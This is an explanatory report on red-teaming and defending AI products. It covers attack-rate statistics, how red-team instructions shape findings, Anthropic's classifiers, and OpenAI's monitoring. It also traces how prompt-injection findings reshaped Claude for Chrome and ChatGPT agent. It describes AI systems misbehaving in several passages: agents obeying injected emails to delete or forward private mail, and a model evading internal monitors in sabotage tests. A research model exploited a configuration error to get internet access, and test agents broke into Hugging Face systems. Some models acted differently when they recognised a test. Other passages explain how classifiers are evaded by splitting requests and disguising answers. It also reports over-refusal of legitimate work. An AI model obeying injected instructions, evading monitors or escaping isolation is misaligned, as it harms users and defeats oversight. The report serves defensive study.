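If a test uses the wrong questions, its results can't be trusted, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had used to test OpenAI's ban on political activities. Only one clearly violated the ban, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so the study's reported success rate of over 80% for this category is weak evidence about safety. Popularity tests can also mislead, as OpenAI found with an April 2025 ChatGPT update that had done well in A/B tests, which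 compare two versions on different groups of users.

Gray Swan's tracker avoids some of these problems. The company runs its own tests on each new release, so readers can compare 54 models on the chemical test. It also keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The size of a model's lead varies with the type of harm. Astra's rate is about a quarter of Neon's for chemical misuse, about half for biological misuse (2.9% against 6.2%), and a tenth for cheating on ordinary tasks (0.8% against 8.0%).

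Small differences take many trials to detect. A few hundred independent trials per model should be enough to tell 1.4% from 5.7%. But GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, had a rate of 2.3% on the chemical test, and distinguishing it from Astra with the usual 95% confidence would take about 1,700 trials of each. Gray Swan tests models for developers and also sells them a form of safety training, according to Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. That commercial interest is a reason to have its methods checked, though a company selling tests to several rivals would also lose a lot by favouring one of them.

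### What a clean result proves

If a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the result rules out rates much above 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

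The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 such tests would come back clean. The 95% does not mean the product has a 95% chance of being safe. Even a rate of 1% may be far too high for a popular product.

Smaller tests prove even less. A team that makes 50 independent attempts against a model with a true rate of 1.4% has about a 49% chance of finding nothing. Larger tests can find much rarer failures. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports more than 272,000 attempts in the agent-hijacking contest where participants broke all 13 models, which averages about 21,000 per model. A flaw that appears once in 5,000 attempts would have about a 98.5% chance of turning up in 21,000 independent attempts, but only about a 6% chance in 300.

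All of these calculations assume that the trials are representative of the attempts the product will face, which is a hard assumption to meet. The team may learn little more from 300 rewordings of the same trick than from one, and no sample can include methods that attackers have yet to invent. If the judge misses a fifth of the harmful answers, the upper limit after 300 apparently clean trials rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

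The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that references to being evaluated appeared much more often in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research considered its own test results less useful for that reason.

### How instructions change the findings

Red teams usually look where they are told to look. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much the wording of those instructions affects what a team finds. The title refers to a well-known result in psychology, that people respond differently to the same problem when it is worded differently.

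The researchers began by reviewing 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. They found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it specifies the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The others are the testers' expertise, the system they attack, the rules they must follow, their role, the scoring method, the format of their reports, the limits on their time or number of attempts, whether they work at the same time, and their incentives. Some instructions were a single line while others exceeded 500 words, and some exercises lasted half an hour while others lasted two weeks. Two teams could therefore test the same product for the same harm under almost entirely different instructions.

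For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the Korean university KAIST and the UK AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each one for three areas of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, making 45 sets in all. For example, the broadest instructions might mention only physical harm, the next would specify loss of life, and the narrowest would add a particular weapon.

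A small open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then served as the red team. It wrote 100 attacks for each set of instructions and used a standard automatic method to refine them against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Technical failures left 20,812 for analysis. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

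| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk described broadly | 18.3% |
| Risk described in moderate detail | 16.1% |
| Risk described very specifically | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

Instruction length was the strongest predictor of success. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the researchers had adjusted for the other features. One plausible but untested explanation, which Feffer and colleagues suggest, is that short instructions leave the attacking model free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it material to work with, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much.

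The effect of specificity depended on the harm. More specific instructions lowered the attack success rate from 19.2% to 15.3% for loss of autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level and then rose to 22.7% at the narrowest. Against the largest target model, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks based on broad instructions about physical harm succeeded, compared with about 5% of those based on narrower ones. Naming a specific danger probably made the model more likely to detect it and refuse.

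Examples and definitions both make an abstract harm more concrete, but they had opposite effects. Feffer and colleagues think an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal.

These effects are large enough to change how a product looks in a report. The researchers estimated that a typical change in the area of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. But their full statistical model, which included the target and all the features of the instructions, explained only about a tenth of the variation in results, so much still depended on the particular attack.

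The evidence on specificity is stronger than the evidence on examples and definitions. The researchers deliberately varied specificity within each text, but whether the instructions included examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts they came from. Some other difference between the texts could explain the results for examples and definitions. The result for definitions was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The overall patterns held when a frontier model was the attacker and when it was the target. This makes it less likely that the results were a quirk of small models, but it does not separate the effects of examples and definitions from those of other differences between the texts.

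No people took part in the simulation, so it cannot show how instructions affect human red teamers. A person may get bored, misunderstand the task, ask the organiser a question, or concentrate on whatever pays best. A person is also unlikely to stop work because the instructions contain a definition of harm. A chemist may ignore an unhelpful example that a novice would copy. The simulation held expertise and time limits fixed and did not involve pay, but all three could change how the wording affects human testers. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for studies of people and hope that theirs will encourage such studies.

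How well a model works may also depend on how people describe the task. OpenAI found that one of its models did worse work when researchers described the task as safety research.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing what instructions the red team was given. They recommend that red teams publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions if the full text would help attackers. This seems right for rates, but the instructions matter less for a single working attack, which the developer needs to fix whatever the tester was told to do.

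### Security theater, or two different jobs?

In an earlier, broader critique from 2024, Feffer and colleagues surveyed the research literature and examined six public cases: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. The teams had different aims, resources and kinds of access. Testers with little time often stuck to harms that were easy to produce, which could leave harder ones untested. The public saw specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases, and there were no common standards for what a developer should disclose.

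These findings led Feffer and colleagues to make the charge of "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without necessarily protecting them. They objected to vague public claims that present red teaming as an answer to every possible risk, but accepted that companies might be using it effectively in private.

They also proposed a list of questions that would make such claims easier to check. Before the exercise, the organisers should say which version they are testing, which safeguards it has, and how much risk they would accept. During the exercise, they should ask whether the testers have the time and computing power a real attacker would have. Afterwards, they should say who will see the report, who is responsible for repairs, and how anyone will know whether the repairs worked.

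Others have asked for more rigour too. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, which draws on a December 2024 workshop, argues that evaluation methods have not kept up with changes in AI. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) calls prompting a model valuable but too narrow, because red teams in other fields often uncover problems in the organisation that built the system.

One reply to the charge of security theater is that finding failures is a different job from measuring how common they are. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teams often aim only to show that a failure is possible or to find problems nobody had thought of. If a tester gets the mail assistant to forward a customer's private messages to a stranger, and can do it again, the company knows it has a problem to fix even without a success rate.

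Finding new failures and measuring risk also require different methods. Someone looking for new failures deliberately spends more time on the weak spots, so their success rate is a poor estimate of the risk. To measure the risk, the team should choose its requests, the number of attempts and the scoring rules in advance, and keep to them even when the results are dull. A developer that wants to do both may need two exercises.

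The reply is a good defence of red teaming as a way to find problems, but it doesn't excuse the vague claims that Feffer and colleagues criticised. A company can reasonably say that its red team found 40 flaws and that it has fixed 35 of them. If it says the product is safe because the red team found very little, it is using the result as a measure of safety, and should publish the number of attempts, the instructions and the scoring rules behind it.

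## How does the blue team defend a product, and at what cost?

Suppose the red team reports that a malicious email got the mail assistant to forward a customer's private messages to a stranger. The blue team must then triage the finding by working out how serious it is, what caused it and what to repair first.

An engineer first sends the same email 50 times to a test account on the version that customers use. The assistant follows the email's instructions 12 times, so the original report was not a one-time result. The engineer then rates the severity. The attack exposes private mail, takes no special skill and could hit any customer whose address the attacker knows, so it takes priority over a jailbreak that only makes the assistant swear.

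The failure had several causes: the model followed instructions in a stranger's email, the input filter checked what the customer typed but not incoming email, and the product let the assistant send messages without asking anyone. The team first requires customers to click to confirm before the assistant writes to a new address. This takes an afternoon to build and works however the attacker words the email. Some customers click without reading, so the team also extends the filter and retrains the model, which will take weeks.

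After each repair, the engineer sends the original email again, along with rewordings of it. The engineer also sends several hundred ordinary messages to check that a customer who really wants to forward a letter still can. The collection becomes a regression test, which the team reruns on every new version in case the old fault returns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the same practice for the GPT-6 Astra model, which had to withstand the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

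A failure that looks like a filter's fault can come from the software around it. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking a new set of filters, one entrant seemed to have beaten them completely. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, traced the result to a bug that retraining the filter would not have fixed. The surrounding software kept delivering up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after a filter had flagged the answer.

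### Layers of defence

Every safeguard fails sometimes, so developers use several and hope that if an attack gets past one, another will stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, calls this "defense in depth". It covers research, use by employees and public release, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

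Further training changes the model itself, so the protection applies wherever the model is used. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker with enough time would still find the other 8.5%. Scores on fixed sets of jailbreaks can also exaggerate progress, because attackers often designed the prompts to beat older models. To check that Astra had learned more than a list of known tricks, OpenAI took half the prompts for the fixed sets in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training.

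Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for instance by filtering its training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists this as a common method. Attackers can't extract knowledge the model never learned, but legitimate scientists can't get that knowledge from the model either.

System instructions are text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. For the mail assistant, they might say to treat incoming mail as information and never as orders. A developer can rewrite them in minutes, which makes them useful in an emergency, but the model may still obey the attacker's text. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. It resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. If a million emails carried attacks like those tested, about 2,100 would still work,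 so the mail assistant should keep its confirmation click.

Classifiers are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. OpenAI's image generator checks the user's text and pictures before it draws anything, then checks the finished image before the user sees it. Speech is harder to check because the listener hears each word as it comes, so OpenAI's voice product checks the conversation as it unfolds and can steer or interrupt a reply. A user has to fool the classifiers as well as the model, and can't argue with a classifier as they can with a chatbot. But an input classifier may miss a request whose danger only becomes clear in the answer, and an output classifier may miss an answer in disguised language. Both may also block people who have done nothing wrong.

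Limits on tools and permissions still work when an attacker has completely fooled the model. For example, an assistant that lacks the ability to send mail can't leak a user's messages that way. Developers have redesigned browser agents on this principle after testing. However, these limits make an assistant less useful to customers, who want it to do things for them. They also don't stop the model from writing harmful text, and they can have flaws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now trains research models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape.

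Account controls let a company treat users differently. Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, and it applies stricter rules for users who are, or seem to be, under 18. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and then to other defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Attackers can get around these controls by opening new accounts, stealing a trusted one, or splitting a job across several accounts so that each part looks innocent. OpenAI lists stolen identities and split-up work among the threats it prepares for.

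### Monitoring and incident response

Monitoring is meant to catch the failures that get past other defenses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for monitoring its agents during training and testing. Lightweight detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response.

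OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The November account also describes a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

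OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The incident is a good argument for paying for both isolation and monitoring, since the monitoring worked when the isolation failed.

Monitoring can catch harm too late or miss it entirely. A fast agent with access to real systems can do a lot in half an hour, and a single harmful answer will already have reached the user by the time it is flagged. A capable model may also be able to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage tasks. The tests were artificial, and Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall than its predecessor, but the results make it hard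 to rely on monitoring alone.

Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that it added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though this varied widely between tasks. For the public release of Astra, the company added similar monitoring wherever the model uses tools. OpenAI warned that the checks might slow or stop users' legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted.

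### How Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers

Companies rarely publish enough to judge a single layer of defense, but Anthropic has for the classifiers it uses to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons misuse. Sharma and colleagues designed the first version to stop universal jailbreaks, which keep working from one question to the next. They reasoned that a novice would need detailed, reliable answers to many different questions and couldn't tell which were wrong.

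The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out what users may ask about, such as high-school chemistry, and what they may not, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and disguises some as jailbreaks, and a model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add ordinary conversations so that the classifiers also learn what not to block. If a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

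They trained two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, at every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops. Because this check runs while the model is writing, the user can start reading at once instead of waiting for a check of the full text.

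Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype by getting it to answer ten prohibited questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six in detail similar to that model's.

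But the prototype also refused far too many legitimate requests, so the team built a more practical version. In automated tests, its classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that got past the model from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

These are good results, but they come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, while the low refusal rate was measured on its successor, which had only automated tests.

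### Why most flags are false

An extra 0.38% of refusals can far outnumber the prohibited requests a product receives. A chatbot might have 10 million chats a day, of which 1,000 seek prohibited help. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest would stop 950 prohibited chats and flag about 40,000 legitimate ones.

- Correct flags: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- False flags: 0.004 × 9,999,000 ≈ 40,000
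- Share of flags that are false: 40,000 ÷ 40,950 ≈ 98%

The classifier wrongly flags only 0.4% of legitimate chats, yet almost all the chats it flags are legitimate, because legitimate chats outnumber prohibited ones by about 10,000 to one. Reducing the false-flag rate to 0.05% would lower the share of flags that are wrong to about 84%, or about 5,000 false flags a day. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the flags to be correct.

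The difference between 98% and 84% has a large effect on staffing. If a person spent two minutes checking each flag, the first classifier would require about 170 reviewers working eight hours a day, and the second about 25. Each classifier would still miss 50 prohibited chats a day, and the people behind those chats could try again.

Given these numbers, a company should also limit what it does in response to a flag. Blocking one answer may be acceptable even if most of the people affected are innocent, since they can usually rephrase the question, but closing their accounts would not be acceptable. A classifier that takes little compute is better used to decide which chats to review more carefully.

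Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than a single flag. If false flags occurred at random at the 0.4% rate, a legitimate user would have about a 1 in 130,000 chance of collecting three in ten chats. But false flags aren't random, because a toxicology teacher, for example, may set off the classifier every week for the same harmless reason.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic designed its next version in response to successful attacks on the old one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a prohibited request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in disguised language, which the output classifier may let through because it doesn't see the question.

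Both attacks exploit the separation between the two classifiers, so the researchers replaced them with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers found fewer serious weaknesses, but computing use rose by 50%.

To reduce the cost, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It cost about a third as much to run and passed on only the most suspicious 10% or so of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per chat, the pair costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The smaller classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check, not a refusal. Newer models and better engineering reduced the cost further.

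The last change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses numbers the chatbot already calculates while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. In an example based on an open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

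Training the probe was harder because each label covers a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin innocently. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly judging a harmless opening to be harmless. The researchers instead weighted each error by exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A harmless opening has a low score and so has little effect on training, while a high score has a large effect, especially if it is wrong. Averaging the scores also prevents one odd word from stopping an answer.

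In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. For those chats, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers agreed more often, so the second added less.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

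| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Rate per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

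The clearest gain is the saving in computing. Anthropic's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which used an unusually large amount of computing. Compared with the old design, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the old design added 23.7% to running costs, as the 2025 version did, the final system would add a little under 1%. OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring agents is not directly comparable, because that system investigates long sequences of actions and looks for misbehaviour by the model as well as by users.

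Most of the fall in over-refusal seems to have come from something other than the new design, perhaps different thresholds or training data. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported for the old design. But when Anthropic rebuilt the old design for this comparison, the rebuilt version refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one.

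Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk weakness, but no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. One weakness is too few for a reliable estimate of the rate. If the final system were no better than the old design, 198,000 attempts would turn up one weakness or none about 12% of the time, assuming independent attempts. Red teamers found 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one, which is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards along the way, which may explain part of the difference.

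### Making attacks expensive

Anthropic's classifiers improved through repeated rounds of attack and repair, as Microsoft's Phi-3 models had. OpenAI works similarly. Before releasing Astra, it ran regression tests and a new wave of attacks from its latest automated red teamers, and it runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for jailbreaks found later. If repairs are not ready in time, a developer may delay a launch until its classifiers improve.

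Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's system, which combines a small and a large classifier, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust. As with Microsoft's models, the realistic aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth.

Defenses can slow attackers down. Attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of four universal jailbreaks they found against Anthropic's old design. The only one they found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Attackers also risk losing their accounts.

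Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that split up requests and disguised answers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. But the difference between the two suggests that a cleverer attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

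OpenAI makes a similar argument about biological and chemical weapons. It worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defense, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction" for the general public.

This reasoning is sound for long and difficult projects. It is weaker when one answer is enough to do serious damage, or when the attacker can easily afford 100 hours of skilled work. It also depends on keeping successful methods from spreading. Someone may spend weeks finding a universal jailbreak, but if they post it online, others can use it within minutes. After that, the protection depends mostly on how quickly the blue team notices and fixes the weakness.

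## How have red-team findings changed product designs?

Some red-team findings lead a company to change what the product does, rather than only add a filter to block the attack. With the mail assistant, the company could remove the ability to send messages, so that the assistant only writes drafts. It could leave sending off until the customer turns it on, require the customer to confirm each message, or offer the feature to a few hundred volunteers first. Retraining the model to ignore instructions in incoming mail would affect customers the least, because they keep every function, but it also gives the weakest guarantee against the attack.

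These choices are harder to avoid with AI agents that browse the web than with most products. Such an agent reads pages that strangers wrote, often while logged in to its user's accounts, so a prompt injection on one page can reach the user's mail, files or money.

Companies usually announce a product's test results and limits together, so the timing doesn't show that the tests caused the limits. A limit may come from an earlier product, or guard against an attack that nobody has yet demonstrated. The developer's own wording is usually the best evidence of cause, although developers like to present their testing as influential.

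### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its Claude model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking after reading an email that posed as a security notice from an employer, asked for messages to be deleted and claimed no confirmation was needed.

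Anthropic then rewrote the system instructions and added classifiers that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. With the new safeguards, the attack success rate fell to 11.2%, and Claude recognised the deletion email as probable phishing. Separate tests covered four kinds of attack that exist only in browsers, such as instructions in form fields that a person cannot see. In those tests, the rate fell from 35.7% to 0%.

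All these figures come from an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude takes most actions without asking permission. Other pilot users had more protection because they chose which sites Claude could use, and Claude asked them before it published anything, bought anything or shared personal data. Anthropic also blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content. An assistant that cannot open a bank's website is less useful, but a successful attack there could harm the user far more than losing an email would.

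Anthropic directly linked the size of the pilot to its testing. It limited the pilot to 1,000 Max plan subscribers and said it had to fix the remaining vulnerabilities before a general release. It described the confirmations and blocked sites as defences against prompt injection, but did not attribute either to a particular test result.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. If each of the 1,000 pilot users had faced one attack like those in the test while in autonomous mode, about 112 of the attacks would have worked. That would be unacceptable in a product for the general public, but a pilot limits the damage by limiting the number of users.

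Anthropic tested the extension again in November 2025 with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. For each model, the table gives the share of encountered attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
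| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The August safeguards had halved the success rate on the original test, but they reduced this attacker's success by less than a quarter on every model. The November safeguards reduced it by at least 80%. Anthropic wrote that the improvements had "informed" its decision to open the extension to all Max subscribers, and added that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. In December it extended access to its other paid plans and let company administrators restrict which sites the extension could use.

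Later tests made the November results look less reassuring. The attack success rate on the test Anthropic had developed for the pilot eventually fell to 0% for its newer models, so the company retired that test and adopted stronger attacks from professional red teamers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% of the new attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, even with the best safeguards available in November 2025. In earlier testing, about one in 70 attacks had succeeded against the same configuration.

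Newer models did much better on the same attacks. Opus 5 failed 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Anthropic then added probes that scan what Claude reads, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request before Claude carries it out. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5. Against Fable 5, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, all in scenarios Anthropic judged low-severity.

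Anthropic said these defences gave it the confidence to release the extension to all paying customers in 2026. It also changed the default so that Claude approves actions it considers safe, and users who want to approve them by hand have to change a setting. The announcement does not mention the blocked categories of website, but administrators of Enterprise plans can limit the extension to approved domains.

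Automatic approval makes the agent much more useful, because a person who has to approve every click might as well do the task themselves. People also stop reading requests that appear constantly, whereas a classifier applies the same check to every action. But a classifier that looks for actions outside the user's request may miss an attack that stays within it, such as one that changes the text of a reply the user asked for. Automatic approval also reduces privacy somewhat. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the automated check can see the latest screenshot of the browser, and the company can keep a copy.

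The tradeoff seems reasonable for routine tasks, but manually approving a payment or any other action that is hard to undo takes very little time. Even if attacks rarely succeed, there will be more victims as more people get access.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code in a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) and read from connected services such as Google Drive. An attacker who hijacked it could therefore use one tool to find private data and another to send it out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that, because of this combination of tools, prompt injections could do more damage than in earlier products.

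At launch, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory so that a hijacked agent could not leak what the user had said in earlier conversations. It also restricted the terminal to downloading images and certain datasets, such as commonly used government data. Even a download can leak information, because the requested web address can contain stolen data and the website usually records the address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes this type of attack.

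Another limit, called Watch Mode, kept the user involved by pausing the agent on sensitive sites, such as email or banking, whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also trained the agent to ask for confirmation before sending an email or completing a purchase, and to refuse some tasks, including transfers between financial accounts.

The test results make a good case for these limits, which took away some of the agent's access to data and some of its ways to send data out. On difficult tests of the agent's visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time. It resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, but only 67% of attempts to make it fetch private data. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, had resisted 75% of the same fetching attacks when it ran on the o3 model. These tests covered the model without its surrounding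 safeguards.

Confirmation requests were less dependable than disabling a function because the model had to trigger them. It did so in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in almost every case involving payments, permissions or high-stakes messages.

But OpenAI does not say that particular findings caused these limits. The system card states that outside cybersecurity organisations and OpenAI's own staff attacked the product during development and that their work "informed" its safeguards. It leaves out the details to avoid helping attackers. VentureBeat went further, describing Watch Mode as a direct response to data theft attempted during testing, and the memory restriction as a response to leaks that red teamers had demonstrated. The claim about Watch Mode is doubtful, because OpenAI had carried that feature over from Operator. OpenAI's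 *Operator System Card* shows that Operator also had confirmations. The terminal restrictions are more likely to have come from red-team findings, since terminal access was new, but they may simply have been a precaution.

The link between findings and repairs is much clearer for biological misuse. OpenAI gave early access to 16 experienced red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. Of their 179 submissions, 110 reported conversations they considered unsafe, and 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before launch, the company either fixed each problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let an attacker past some layers of defence but not all.

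The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair, and OpenAI patched all seven. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the institute's work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its rules, and some to train its classifiers further. The institute also found configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave without a moderation check. Its testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning, and OpenAI had turned off account bans for them, so they could find weaknesses that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find.

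These safeguards also blocked legitimate work. OpenAI trained the agent never to give detailed practical help on biology that could serve both good and harmful purposes, and the specialists reported 25 cases where it refused requests it should have answered. On a deliberately hard test, the monitoring model caught 84% of the content it was meant to block, but about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. The company accepted more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous content, and planned a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

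AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that although OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities the red teamers found, outsiders can't tell how hard it would be to find more. A final round of attacks on the repaired product would show this better than a count of repairs. The UK institute's later tests provide a partial answer. It needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and it set off so many alarms while developing them that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

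CAISI, the US centre, found two further flaws after testing the released product. Both were ordinary software vulnerabilities, and CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Customers lost no functions, which makes this kind of repair much easier to approve than switching off memory.

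OpenAI kept the limits that involve the user and relaxed some of the others. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still lists confirmations for high-impact actions and Watch Mode on certain sites. Memory has partly returned in OpenAI's Atlas browser, where the agent could use stored memories of the user's browsing if the user had enabled them, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

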